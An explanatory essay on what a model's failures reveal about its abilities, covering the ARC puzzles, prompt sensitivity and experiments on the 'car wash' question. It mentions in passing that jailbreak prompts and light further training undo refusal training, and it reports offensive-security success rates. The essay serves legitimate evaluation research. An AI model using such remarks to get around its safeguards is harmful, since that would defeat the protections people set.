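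All three models did badly when they received the puzzles as images. But sometimes a model stated the intended rule and still produced the wrong grid, because it had misjudged something like the grid's dimensions. A score based only on the grids would have made this look like a failure of abstract reasoning. Models do much better on such puzzles when the input is text, with a number for each color, which also suggests that vision was a large part of the problem.

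On the text versions, accuracy also overestimated the models' ability. When the models got the grid right, they stated the intended rule only about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. On one puzzle, o3 gave a rule that didn't fit the examples but happened to produce the correct grid. Mitchell concludes that accuracy alone can both overestimate and underestimate a model's general ability.

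The stated rules are useful evidence because they almost always matched the models' grids, whether or not the grids were correct. But they are still outputs, and a model can describe a process it didn't follow. Some of the 30% were rules that fitted the examples but weren't the ones the puzzle's designer intended. Millière and Rathkopf warn against dismissing a solution just because people would have found a different one. An unintended rule that also works on new puzzles shows a real ability of a different kind, though one that works only because of how the researchers numbered the colors probably doesn't.

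### Can the view excuse any failure?

Gwern Branwen wrote on the gwern.net page *GPT 3* that "Sampling Can Prove The Presence Of Knowledge But Not The Absence", where sampling means having the model generate replies. He reasoned that GPT-3 could fail because of a poor prompt, too few examples or bad sampling settings, even when it had the knowledge.

The logic is sound if knowledge means that some setup exists in which the model succeeds for the right reasons, because one such success proves that the setup exists, while no number of failures can rule out every possible setup. But the first half of the line is too strong without the words "for the right reasons". Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic, gave plenty of correct answers by reading people's body language. A single correct choice between walking and driving proves very little because it could easily be a guess, whereas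 a correct proof of a new theorem is hard to get by chance.

The second half leads to the main objection to the view, which is that a defender can excuse any failure by saying that a better setup might exist. Someone could claim on these grounds that GPT-3 understood grape juice perfectly, or that a pocket calculator understands poetry but nobody has found the right input. Because the view is compatible with every possible result, we can't use it to learn what a particular model can do.

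Defenders can reply that an excuse for a failure counts only if they can name the auxiliary factor, vary it, and show that performance changes. Millière and Rathkopf set out what this requires for grammar. Asking a model to judge a sentence is a real demand because it lowers performance, and it's auxiliary because judging sentences on request is different from tracking whether they are grammatical.

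Using larger numbers in an arithmetic problem lowers performance only because it makes the arithmetic harder. Hu and Frank contrast this with putting the same sum into a story, which changes what else the solver has to do. If a model solves the bare sum but fails when it's in a story, we have reason to think it can do the arithmetic. If it succeeds with small numbers but fails with large ones, we have learned the limits of its arithmetic. Whether a difficulty is auxiliary depends on what the test is for. Misreading a grid is an auxiliary problem in a test of abstract reasoning, but a test of vision should detect it.

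The reply works best when researchers can remove the suspected factor and leave everything else alone. Lampinen came close to this, and so did the experiment with Huginn-0125, which changed only the number of rounds. Millière and Rathkopf say that looking inside the model is better still, because it can show whether the factor caused the failure. Most testers can't do this with the leading commercial models, and even reading probabilities has become harder. In 2023, two days before Hu and Levy's paper was accepted, OpenAI stopped letting developers obtain the probabilities of arbitrary tokens from one of its GPT-3.5 models.

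Sometimes researchers remove the suspected cause of a failure and the failure remains. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, which could be because of their vocal tracts. So researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, with a human family and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never its grammar. Firestone takes this as a reason to be more confident that chimpanzees lack the competence for language. He makes a similar argument about nine image-recognition networks. They learned to judge whether two shapes were touching, or whether one enclosed the other, but did little or no better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same. Since the networks could handle other questions about the same type of picture, an unfamiliar format is a poor explanation for the failure. The Apple team's kiwi problem is a similar case,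 because solved examples in the prompt hardly helped.

A success on the new test needs checking as well. Mitchell describes a 2007 study in which infants watched one puppet help a climber up a hill and another push it down. They nearly always reached for the helper, apparently showing a preference for kindness long before they could talk about it. In 2012 other researchers pointed out that the climber bounced at the top of the hill only in the helpful scenes. When they moved the bounce to the other scenes, the infants preferred the other puppet. The original study's first author disputed their version of the experiment, but in 2024 a much larger replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. The original test made very few demands on the infants, yet the hidden competence it seemed to reveal may not exist.

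The same problem would arise if someone argued that a model failed the car wash question because the distance distracted it. The model would probably answer correctly if 50 meters were changed to 5 kilometers, but so would a model that knew only that people drive long distances. Leaving the distance out would be a better test, because the model couldn't rely on it for either answer. If the model then reliably recommended driving and explained that the car had to be there, that would suggest the distance had interfered. A critic could still say that ignoring a tempting detail is part of everyday reasoning, and that objection would be reasonable for someone who wants to know whether to trust the model's advice.

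## The case that ability is a success rate under stated conditions

Someone who wants to rely on a model's advice needs to know how often the advice is right. But "Can it answer the car wash question?" leaves open which questions count as examples of the ability, what the test setup is, and how often the model has to succeed. On this view, "can it do X?" has no definite answer until someone specifies these conditions. People who argue over a single failure have often assumed different ones.

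Some machine learning researchers define capability along these lines. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines it as a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar questions, and calls a single failure "an observation rather than a diagnosis". *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) gives a formula, on which a model *M* has a capability if

average of *m*(*M*; *q*, *p*) ≥ *τ*

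Here *m* is the model's score on question *q* with prompt *p*, and *τ* is a baseline. The average covers a stated range of questions and prompts, so one failure barely changes it. It has to be significantly above the baseline and stay there when the wording changes slightly. For a choice between walking and driving, a sensible baseline is 50%, the score expected from random guessing.

### The naive test

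In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin start from a test they consider plainly inadequate. The tester runs the model once, on one question in one setup, and concludes that it has the ability if it succeeds and lacks it if it fails. People use this test when they judge a model's ability from a single screenshot.

To show what is wrong with it, they imagine Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. We hand him one forgery and he calls it a forgery. He could have been guessing, so we would want to see him do it with many vases. They call this requirement reliability.

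Imagine a model called UNIFORM that ignores its prompt and picks every token at random, with equal probability. If its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, it will produce any particular ten-token answer about once in 10⁵⁰ runs. It also has a tiny chance of producing any proof or poem that a real model has written. If one success were enough to show an ability, UNIFORM would be able to do almost anything. *Agents' Abilities* (Jaster 2020) quotes the philosopher Anthony Kenny making the same point about a hopeless darts player who hits the bull's-eye once in a lifetime.

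The second requirement is that a definition of ability should distinguish competence from performance, so that an ability can stay the same while the results change. Kevin doesn't lose his expertise when he misjudges vases in a dark room. Likewise, when a trick prompt (a "jailbreak") gets a model to do something it normally refuses, the prompt probably hasn't given the model a new ability.

Finally, success must not be a coincidence. Kevin may have seen all these vases before and memorized the labels. Or he may be separating worn vases from well-kept ones, in a collection where the worn ones happen to be the forgeries. Harding and Sharadin's example for language models is a user who writes "Whatever I ask, output 57" and then asks for 23 + 34. The model answers 57, which is correct, but it hasn't added anything. Nor has a model that is asked for a random number between 50 and 60 and happens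 to choose 57.

This happens in real tests too. BERT, an early language model from Google, scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. In 2019 researchers found that three simple rules could explain much of its success. One rule was to say yes when the sentences shared enough words. BERT did worse on new examples where the rules gave wrong answers.

### Why "some setup" is too weak

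An obvious fix is to say that a model can do X if it reliably does X in at least one setup. Harding and Sharadin suggest that most people in machine learning mean something like this. The definition excludes lucky guesses, because the success has to be reliable, and it allows for failures caused by bad conditions, such as a dark room, because one good setup is enough.

The repaired definition doesn't deal with coincidence. The prompt is part of the setup, and a tester can use any rule for turning a question into a prompt. Suppose the rule adds the two numbers and tells the model to output the total. For 23 and 34 it produces "Whatever I ask, output 57", and for 20 and 11 it produces "Whatever I ask, output 31". The model will be right nearly every time, so by the repaired definition it can add, although the rule has done all the adding. By the same definition, a model has any ability whose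 answers a tester can put in the prompt.

### Succeeding when it tries

Harding and Sharadin solve this by adapting the old idea that people can do whatever they would do if they tried. In their version, a model can do X if and only if there is some set of background conditions in which, across the relevant questions, it reliably succeeds at X whenever its output is best explained by its being directed at doing X.

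They use "trying" as shorthand for the "if" part and don't mean that a model has a will. They also propose a way to test for it. An output counts as an attempt at X if

- it changes when the tester changes something that matters to X, and
- it stays the same when the tester changes something that doesn't.

If a model answers 23 + 34 by adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 but not when the question is reworded as "the sum of 23 and 34". The model told to output 57 fails the first check because it will still output 57 for 24 + 34. The model that picks a random number will probably fail the second, because it is likely to pick a different number when the question is reworded. A model can also try to add and fail. One that answers 58 to both wordings of the original question, and 59 when 23 becomes 24, responds to the right changes but gets the sum wrong.

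To evaluate a model, the tester writes many questions and runs them in several setups. The tester then discards every output that isn't an attempt, using a rule chosen in advance. If a model refuses to write a scam email, for example, the refusal doesn't count as a failed attempt. The model has the ability if it reliably succeeds on the remaining outputs in at least one setup.

The method gives an odd result for the car wash question. The right answer changes if the errand is buying a gift card, but not if the distance is 100 meters instead of 50. Suppose a model recommends walking in all of these cases because the distance is short. Its answer doesn't respond to the errand, so by this method it wasn't trying to work out what the errand requires. The tester therefore throws out its wrong answer, and the failure that made the question famous doesn't count against the model.

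A critic could fairly call that an excuse. Harding and Sharadin guard against this by treating the evidence as weaker the more outputs the tester discards, and they warn against claiming an ability when a model tries on only a narrow range of questions. We learn very little from a model that tries 12 questions out of 1,000 and gets all 12 right, even though its success rate is 100%. We would learn a lot more if it tried 800 and got 780 right. When we care about what a model will do in practice, they also suggest reporting how often it tries. That would be the more important number for the car wash question, since a user who gets bad advice doesn't care whether the model was trying.

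The test also has practical limits. Most models draw their replies at random, so a tester would need to compare how often the answers change rather than look at one pair of outputs. For some tasks, such as translation, Harding and Sharadin admit that any change to the input may matter, which leaves nothing to use for the second part of the test.

### Scores as inferences

Harding and Sharadin ask what it means to have an ability, while Nathanael Jo and Ashia Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that the meaning of a test score depends on a theory of capability that most testers never state. Jo and Wilson start with a program that detects a rare disease. If one person in 1,000 has the disease, a program that calls everyone healthy is right 99.9% of the time but useless. We see this easily because we know what the program is for. It's much less clear what a general-purpose model's average score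 on a mixed set of questions measures.

Taking the average as the model's ability is already a theory, on which every question is equally informative and the errors are random. Item response theory, which many exam boards use, assumes something else. In its simplest form, the probability of a correct answer is

*P*(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*aθ* − *b*)))

where *θ* is the test taker's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how strongly success on that question depends on ability. With *a* = 1, a model of ability 1 has an 88% chance on a question of difficulty −1 and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 2. A failure on the easy question lowers the estimate of the model's ability more than a failure on the hard one. Critics who care most about simple failures are implicitly using a theory more like this than like a plain average.

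A third kind of theory divides ability into separate skills. For example, 3 + 4 − 1 requires both addition and subtraction. A test taker with both skills may still slip, and one without them may guess correctly. The theory assigns a probability to each, and the probability of a slip is the chance of a false negative.

Jo and Wilson applied four such theories to the same answers, which seven openly available models gave on eight tasks, with several wordings of each question. Averages and item response theory mostly ranked the models in the same order. But one Qwen model had the same accuracy on two tasks and a higher estimated ability on one, because that task's questions were harder.

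The skill-based theories disagreed more. In one analysis, weak social reasoning was the only possible explanation for poor results at recommending movies. The other analysis added world knowledge as a skill, attributed some of the failures to a lack of it, and gave the same models markedly higher scores for social reasoning based on the same answers. This demonstration used fairly small models and doesn't establish which analysis was right, but it does show that even after many failures, a tester can't say which ability is missing without assuming which abilities the questions need. A model that gets the car wash question wrong might not know what happens at a car wash, or might know but not use that knowledge.

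Jo and Wilson also explain why repeating a question isn't enough. They write a model's score on a question roughly as

score = ability + wording + settings + context + random error

where the middle terms are shifts that a particular setup causes. If a tester asks the same question 100 times in the same setup, the random errors tend to cancel out, but the shifts stay. The result is a good estimate of the success rate for that wording and those settings, and possibly a poor estimate for any others. Using many wordings helps, but only if their effects cancel out on average. We can't fully check that, because nobody knows the whole range of ways in which people might ask.

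They recommend that testers publish a short card with each score. The card would state what a higher score means, what skills the questions require, which conditions the testers varied, and whether another theory gives the same result. They answer the complaint that developers only need quick, rough numbers by saying that rough numbers also rest on assumptions, and that recording those assumptions needn't slow anyone down.

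### How often is often enough?

Even when we know the rate and the conditions, whether we should say a model "can" do a task depends on the use. Suppose a model succeeds at breaking into computer networks one time in 100. An attacker who runs it 1,000 times can expect about ten break-ins and may not mind the failures. Now suppose a medical tool is right 99 times in 100. If it answers 10,000 questions a day, about 100 of the answers are wrong, and the patients can't tell which ones. We could reasonably say that the first model can break into networks and that the second can't yet be trusted with patients, although the second succeeds 99 times as often.

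Harding and Sharadin accept this and say that for some harmful abilities, a single situation in which the model succeeds may be cause for concern. The security company Irregular treats its results similarly. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes success rates on its hardest tests as low, but adds that each success meant breaking into a current, widely used system. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the newer model succeeded 59% of the time on average in a set of attack scenarios, and at least once in nine out of ten long ones. A defender should worry more about the second figure. (It is the kind of figure that pass@k gives, while a stricter measure, pass^k, gives the chance that all of *k* tries succeed.)

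In medicine, a model's average score can make it look too good. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) discusses HealthBench, a test of 5,000 health conversations that 262 physicians helped to develop. The best models had doubled their average scores within a year, but their worst-case performance was about a third lower, and they were still unreliable in emergencies. These numbers describe 2025 models and are out of date, but the reason for looking at the worst cases still holds. Jaster similarly says that we may judge an emergency doctor by how few of her patients die, not by how many recover completely.

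If the required rate changes with the use, a model can gain or lose an "ability" without changing. Jaster, who defends a success-rate theory of human abilities, answers this objection by saying that ordinary talk already works this way. Someone who "can play the piano" at a family party might not count as able to at a conservatory. Two people who agree on how often and how well she plays can disagree only about whether to call that an ability. For a model, too, it's more useful to publish the rate and the conditions than a yes or no.

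### Understanding and bad conditions

Those who think simple failures reveal missing abilities can object that a success rate of 90% doesn't settle whether the model *understands* that a car has to be at the car wash. Harding and Sharadin partly concede this. Their test looks only at behavior, so it can't distinguish real understanding from mere sensitivity to patterns of words if both would lead to the same behavior in every possible setup. They think researchers may have to look inside the models to tell them apart.

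But if understanding and a learned pattern always led to the same behavior, the critics couldn't use a failed test as evidence that understanding is missing. Their better argument is that behavior would differ somewhere. A model that understands errands should cope with errands nobody thought to test, while a model that has picked up a pattern may not. This is a serious point, because a success rate applies only to the conditions the tester sampled, and users keep bringing new ones. Defenders of the rate view can also test new errands, but they can't promise in advance that the rate will hold.

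Those who distinguish competence from performance have a different complaint. Suppose a model answers correctly 95% of the time with one system prompt and 5% of the time with each of nine others. Its average is 14%, far below the 50% expected from coin flips, so it lacks the ability under the definition in *The Master Key Hypothesis* if the range of prompts includes all ten. That seems wrong for a model that nearly always succeeds under good conditions. Harding and Sharadin would say it has the ability, provided it was trying and the good prompt didn't supply the answer. For the same reason, they think a fair comparison between two models uses the best setup for each, even if the setups differ.

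Two people who both define ability as a success rate can therefore still disagree about whether a model has a particular ability. The usual solution is to separate what something can do in general from what it can do in its current situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) explains that a trained tennis player who is miles from a court and has no racquet can serve in the first sense but not the second. Harding and Sharadin make a similar distinction for a model behind a perfect filter that blocks every harmful output. The product can't produce harmful text, but the model still can, and that will matter if someone steals the model and runs it without the filter.

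### Is "trying" too obscure?

Both groups may feel that "trying" explains one unclear idea with another. Kittle (2023), in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*, objects to using "trying" in a general theory of "can", because we also say that an asteroid can cause a mass extinction, and asteroids don't try to do anything. Jaster adds that if trying is itself an action, we'll need to explain the ability to try, then the ability to try to try, and so on.

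Neither objection seriously weakens Harding and Sharadin's account. It isn't meant to cover everything that "can" do something, and it defines trying by how outputs respond to changes, not as a further action that the model has to be able to perform. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) also tried to measure something close to trying. It used small tasks to estimate what models could do, then checked whether they made full use of those abilities in larger tasks. Most models were fairly good at estimating the height of a block from noisy measurements when that was all they had to do, and much worse when it was one step in a longer task. The models might not have been fully trying, or the longer task might have been harder in ways the small ones didn't capture. The measurement therefore doesn't fully separate lack of effort from lack of ability.

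The philosopher Keith Lehrer imagined a harder case, in which someone has such a horror of red candy that he can't bring himself to reach for a piece. He would succeed if he tried to take one, yet he seems unable to take one. Similarly, a developer might in principle train a model so thoroughly that no prompt could get it to try to write hate speech. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but we'd want to say that the training had removed the ability.

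Jaster's theory handles this easily. She calculates how often a person succeeds across the relevant situations in which they intend to. If there are no such situations, the calculation divides by zero, so there is no success rate and therefore no ability. Harding and Sharadin suggest also requiring that some suitable action be "practically available" to the model, which they measure by the probability the model gives to outputs that would count as doing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that nobody has explained what makes an action available to a person without relying on the idea of ability. Language models have output probabilities, so the condition may work better for them than for people.

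As far as anyone has shown, no developer has such perfect training yet. Harding and Sharadin note that a little further training easily undoes a model's refusal training, and that the right prompts get around it. So when a current model refuses a dangerous request, that is weak evidence that it couldn't have carried the request out.

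## Does a better prompt reveal an ability or supply the answer?

The right prompt can also turn a wrong answer into a right one. If the new prompt brought out an ability the model already had, the earlier failure was a false negative. If the prompt supplied the answer, or the hard part of it, the model may really have lacked the ability. The prompt "Whatever I ask, output 57" plainly supplies the answer, but most prompts that help are harder to classify.

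### Wording and format

In the best-known example of a helpful prompt, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) added "Let's think step by step" after each question. The main model was text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. The model wrote out its working, then received the question and working again with a phrase asking for the final answer. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic problems with several steps, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K.

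The added sentence contains no facts about the problems, and it helped with several kinds of task, so it can't have supplied the answers. It got the model to write out its working before answering, which also gives a model more computation to use. But it didn't help with everyday knowledge, the area closest to the car wash question. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell from 68.8% to 64.6%.

Another result from the same experiment suggests that such gains don't always come from better reasoning. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the model scored 12.7% without the sentence and 54.8% with it. Since guessing would score about 50%, the 12.7% probably means that many replies were in a form the grader couldn't use. The apparent 42-point gain disappeared when Kojima and colleagues asked for the answer with the phrase "The answer is", as the model then scored 54.3% without written reasoning and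 52.3% with it.

Even changes that don't alter a prompt's meaning can affect a score. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only the formatting of prompts, such as capital letters, spacing and the marks between fields. They tried ten formats on each of 53 tasks and measured the gap in accuracy between the best and the worst. The largest gap was 76 points, on LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, and the median was 7.5 points. The best format for one model was often a poor one for another. When LLaMA-2-13B was compared with the much larger LLaMA-2-70B, there was a 14% chance that a new format would turn one model's lead of at least two points into a lead of at least two points for the other.

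In *State of What Art?* (2024), Mizrahi and colleagues found similar effects when they paraphrased instructions. They tested 20 models on 39 tasks, with more than 6.5 million test items in all, according to *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026). The wording changed both the models' scores and their ranking. The researchers recommend averaging over many prompts to measure how robust a model is, but using each model's best prompt when choosing a model to build a product on. The second recommendation matches Harding and Sharadin's view of fair comparisons.

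Some of this variation came from the grading. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. When they graded multiple-choice questions by comparing the probabilities of the listed options, Google's Gemma-2 scored between 25% and 90% on a set of science questions depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged the written answers, the standard deviation was half a point. The ranking of four open models also became more consistent, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92. A good rule-based grader could do as well as a model judge. On a set of mathematics problems, where the grading software recognized equivalent expressions, the rankings were stable even without a model judge.

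Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity may be more a fault of evaluation than of the models. Their evidence is good for the average scores of the models they tested, which did not include the LLaMA-2 models behind the figure of 76 points. But an average can stay stable while results on individual questions change. People also marked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The model was right with some templates and wrong with others on 27% of the questions, and on 48% of those from GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Random draws can't explain this, because the software always picked the most probable token. Such flips largely cancel out in a benchmark with a thousand questions, but one flip changes the whole result of a test with a single question.

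Models with a reasoning mode seem less sensitive to wording, at least on exams. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight of them 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. The prompts were a plain request for the answer, a detailed description of an expert's method, and an instruction to reply with only a single letter. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%, and Claude Opus 4 stayed between 97.8% and 98.0%. Scores this high leave almost no room for a better prompt to help, but a worse one could have lowered them substantially, and none did. Two small models that scored around 60% also showed no significant differences between prompts.

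Changing a task's format or the phrasing of a request can still affect how a model performs. In *EduArt* (2026), a test of art history, models that scored above 94% on multiple choice could fall below 25% when they had to complete a text, and below 10% when they had to find errors in one. Recognizing a right answer is easier than producing one, so the drop isn't just a grading fault. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) cites a finding that AI agents handling email left out actions when users made their requests indirectly.

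Repeating a prompt won't reveal a model's sensitivity to wording, as Jo and Wilson pointed out. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), researchers asked models to pick the top 20 genes from the same data, using two prompts with similar meanings. For some models, the two lists hardly overlapped, even when each prompt produced nearly the same list every time.

### Two experiments with the car wash question

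Heejin Jo, an independent researcher, found some very large effects of prompts on the car wash question. Jo had built InterviewMate, a system that coaches people during job interviews, and noticed that it answered "drive" when other assistants answered "walk". To find out why, Jo separated its system prompt into four layers and tested them on Claude Sonnet 4.5:

- a role, which told the model that it was an expert advisor
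- STAR, a method from interview training in which the model states the Situation, Task, Action and Result in that order
- a profile of a user named Sarah, who was at home with her 2022 Honda Civic parked in the driveway
- background of the kind a product might retrieve from stored documents, including that the car needed washing after a road trip

Jo ran each combination 20 times.

| System prompt | Correct first replies (of 20) |
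|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Role | 0 |
| Role and profile | 6 |
| Role and STAR | 17 |
| Role, STAR and profile | 19 |
| All four layers | 20 |

STAR helped far more than the profile, even though the profile included the car's location and STAR contained nothing about cars. Jo credits STAR's Task step. In all 17 correct replies with the role and STAR, the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash, while in the three wrong ones it described the task as getting the person there. Once the reply contains a sentence about moving the car, "drive" is the natural continuation. This explanation is plausible, but the model wrote both the task description and the answer, so whatever made it favor driving may have produced both.

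With only 20 trials, the rates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for 17 correct replies runs from about 64% to 95%. The difference between the profile and STAR is too large to attribute to chance (p = 0.001), but the differences among the last three rows could be due to chance. If two prompts worked equally well, a gap as large as that between 17 and 20 correct replies would appear about 23% of the time. Jo credits the profile with 10 extra points and the background with 5, but 20 trials are too few to support such a precise split.

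When the model got the question wrong, Jo asked, "How will I get my car washed if I am walking?" With no system prompt, the model corrected itself 19 times out of 20. Jo acknowledges that this follow-up is leading. It points directly at the problem, so the corrections are weak evidence of what the model could have worked out alone.

A second experiment, in March 2026, used the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the short prompt containing only the role and STAR, the model was right 20 times out of 20, and then 100 out of 100 in a longer run. But with the same STAR steps inside InterviewMate's own prompt, which had grown to more than 60 lines, the model was right 0 times out of 20 with one user profile and 6 out of 20 with another.

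*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* attributes the drop to the order of the reply. The long prompt told the model to "lead with specifics" and to keep most answers between 30 and 60 words. Jo argues that these instructions made the model give its conclusion first. Reasoning that comes after an answer can't improve it. In a separate manual test, one reply began with "Short answer: Walk." It then went through the STAR steps, stated that the car had to be there, and ended by telling the user to drive.

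That reply shows the mechanism strikingly, but it isn't typical. In the condition that scored 0%, none of the 20 replies mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash, even after giving the answer. In the condition that scored 30%, seven replies mentioned it, and only the five of those that didn't count as correct could fit the pattern. The long prompt also differed from the short one in other ways, such as telling the model to play a job candidate. Jo didn't run a direct test, which would remove only the instructions about answering first. Jo also didn't test Sonnet 4.6 without a system prompt, so the newer model might have answered correctly without STAR.

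One author ran both experiments, using one question and two models from one company. They leave little doubt that the prompt can determine whether a model answers this question correctly, but they can't show whether STAR got the model to take the car into account or just made it more likely to recommend driving.

### Asking two questions instead of one

Li and colleagues designed a test for this problem. A model might answer "drive" because the car has to be at the car wash, or because it tends to recommend driving whatever the errand. To separate the two, they pair each question with an altered one that lacks the hidden requirement, like the gift card question. They call the difference between the two results selectivity:

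*S* = *p*_A − *p*_R

Here *p*_A is how often the model chooses to drive when the requirement is active, and *p*_R is how often it does so when the requirement is removed. Selectivity is 1 for a model that always gets both questions right and 0 for a model that ignores the requirement, whether it always drives, always walks or flips a coin.

Suppose we ask two models each question seven times. The first answers "drive" 6 times out of 7 when the errand is washing the car and 5 times out of 7 when it is buying the gift card. Its selectivity is 6/7 − 5/7 = 1/7, or about 0.14. The second answers "drive" 5 times out of 7 for the car wash and never for the gift card, so its selectivity is 5/7, or about 0.71. The first model looks better on the original question alone, with 86% accuracy against 71%, but its answer hardly depends on the errand.

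Li and colleagues in effect quantify part of Harding and Sharadin's test for whether a model is trying, but they keep the wrong answers that Harding and Sharadin would discard.

### How distance affects the answer

Li and colleagues directly measured the probabilities that seven open models assigned to "walk" and "drive". They varied the distance from 10 meters to 100 kilometers for trips to a car wash and to a coffee shop. The best way to get coffee depends on the distance, but washing the car requires bringing it along, so a model that treated the car as necessary would prefer driving to the car wash at every distance.

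In all seven models, the preference for walking to the car wash weakened with distance in much the same way as the preference for walking to the coffee shop. The need to bring the car shifted preferences toward driving by roughly the same amount at every distance. For Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, the score for walking over driving at 10 meters was 8.4 for the coffee shop and 4.9 for the car wash, which means that walking to the car wash was still about 130 times as probable as driving there. The model switched to driving at 2 kilometers for the car wash and at 5 kilometers for the coffee shop.

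Six of the seven models preferred walking in all six wordings of the original car wash question. The exception, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving in all six, but its preference also varied with distance. It favored walking only slightly (a score of 0.9) even to a coffee shop 10 meters away, so a shift of ordinary size was enough to make it choose driving. On a larger set of free-text questions in which some object had to be at the destination, it was right only 32% of the time.

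These results don't fit neatly with the idea that the models either had or lacked the relevant ability. The need for the car affected their answers, but as one consideration among others rather than as a requirement. But the researchers measured the probabilities before the models wrote out any reasoning, so the curves show their immediate choices. A model might do better if it reasoned first.

### One hundred pairs

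To test more situations, Li and colleagues built CORE-100, a set of 100 scenarios, each with two versions that differ by only a few words. In one scenario, changing "couch" to "lamp" reverses the best choice, because a person can carry a lamp. Five people judged each version. A scenario stayed in the set only if at least four agreed on the answer to each version and the edit reversed the answer.

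In July 2026 the researchers gave the scenarios to ten models, with seven tries per version and no system prompt. The table shows results for three of the models and the human raters. The first two columns show how often each chose the action that the hidden requirement calls for.

| | Requirement active (*p*_A) | Requirement removed (*p*_R) | Selectivity (*S*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 |
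| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 |

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed an active requirement but came fourth in selectivity, because it often acted on requirements that weren't there. All ten models made that mistake more often than they missed an active requirement. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro scored higher than the human raters, whose score is somewhat inflated because the same ratings were used to choose which scenarios to keep.

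To find out whether a model's answer depends on the requirement, we need to check for both mistakes, even though they aren't equally bad. Driving to buy a gift card wastes a little fuel, while walking to the car wash defeats the purpose of the trip. That's a good reason to weigh them differently when choosing an assistant.

The models still did worst on scenarios like the car wash, in which an object has to be at the destination. They chose the right action 73% of the time, compared with at least 92% for every other type. GPT-5.4 was right only 47% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were always right, perhaps partly because they had seen the famous question in training. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 69% of the time, though in Jo's experiment it had failed the car wash question all 20 times with no system prompt. The setups differed, but a tester who had tried only that question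 would have badly underestimated the model on others like it.

### Prompts that stop helping

Li and colleagues then tested whether prompts could improve selectivity. They tried three instructions on four models, making 12 comparisons:

- think step by step
- list the conditions necessary for the goal
- break the goal down into the steps or resources it requires

Even if none of the instructions had any effect, there would be a 46% chance that at least one of the 12 comparisons would fall below p = 0.05, assuming they were independent. The researchers therefore fixed their analysis in advance and corrected for the number of comparisons. The only improvement that remained statistically significant was a 0.04 increase in DeepSeek R1's selectivity from breaking down the goal. Six of the 12 estimated effects were negative.

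A fourth prompt, analyzed separately, told the models to imagine that the most conspicuous resource or place was unavailable. DeepSeek R1's accuracy on active requirements barely changed, but it more often reported requirements that didn't apply, and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53. A test with only the original questions would not have shown this drop.

The same problem can make a prompt look better than it is. On the larger set of free-text questions, listing the necessary conditions raised the share of questions that Llama 4 Scout answered correctly in all ten tries from 51% to 58%. The improvement came from questions without the hidden requirement. On questions that had the requirement, which the prompt was meant to help with, the share fell from 67% to 57%.

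GPT-5.4's results are harder to explain. On the free-text questions, the same prompt improved its results both with and without the requirement, so a general bias toward caution can't explain the gain. But on CORE-100, the prompt slightly lowered its selectivity. The two tests differed in their questions, answer format and grading, and Li and colleagues say they can't tell which difference was responsible. The AI judge for the free-text questions was less reliable when the requirement was absent.

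These findings make Jo's results harder to interpret but don't refute them. Breaking down the goal resembles STAR's Task step, and it clearly helped only one of four models. But Li and colleagues didn't test STAR itself. They used a forced choice between two options and tried only one wording of each instruction. Someone could easily run the missing experiment, which is to give the same models Jo's short prompt with a gift card in place of the car wash and see whether they switch to walking.

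### Three checks on a helpful prompt

When a new prompt turns a failure into a success, the first thing to check is whether the prompt contains the missing fact. Li and colleagues deliberately supplied such facts by adding a clause such as "the couch is far too heavy to carry". For comparison, they added an irrelevant clause of similar length about the couch's gray cover. The useful clause raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy by 16 points more than the irrelevant one, and GPT-OSS-120B's by 12 points more. The models could often use the missing fact once they were given it, so at least part of their difficulty was in working it out. The gains don't show that the models could have worked it out themselves.

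We should also check whether the prompt helps with new questions. If a tester tries many prompts and reports the best, some of that prompt's success will be luck. Suppose a model guesses on 20 yes-or-no questions, with fresh guesses for each prompt. The best of 50 prompts would typically get about 15 right, or 75%, by luck alone. On new questions, that prompt would score around 50%. "Let's think step by step" passes this check for arithmetic, because the same sentence helped on several sets of problems that the researchers hadn't used to design it. Nobody has shown that STAR helps with new questions, since Jo used only one question.

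Finally, the gain should also appear in a paired test. This matters most when there are only two possible answers, because a prompt can raise the score just by making the model give one of them more often. It matters less for arithmetic, where giving the same answer every time would score poorly.

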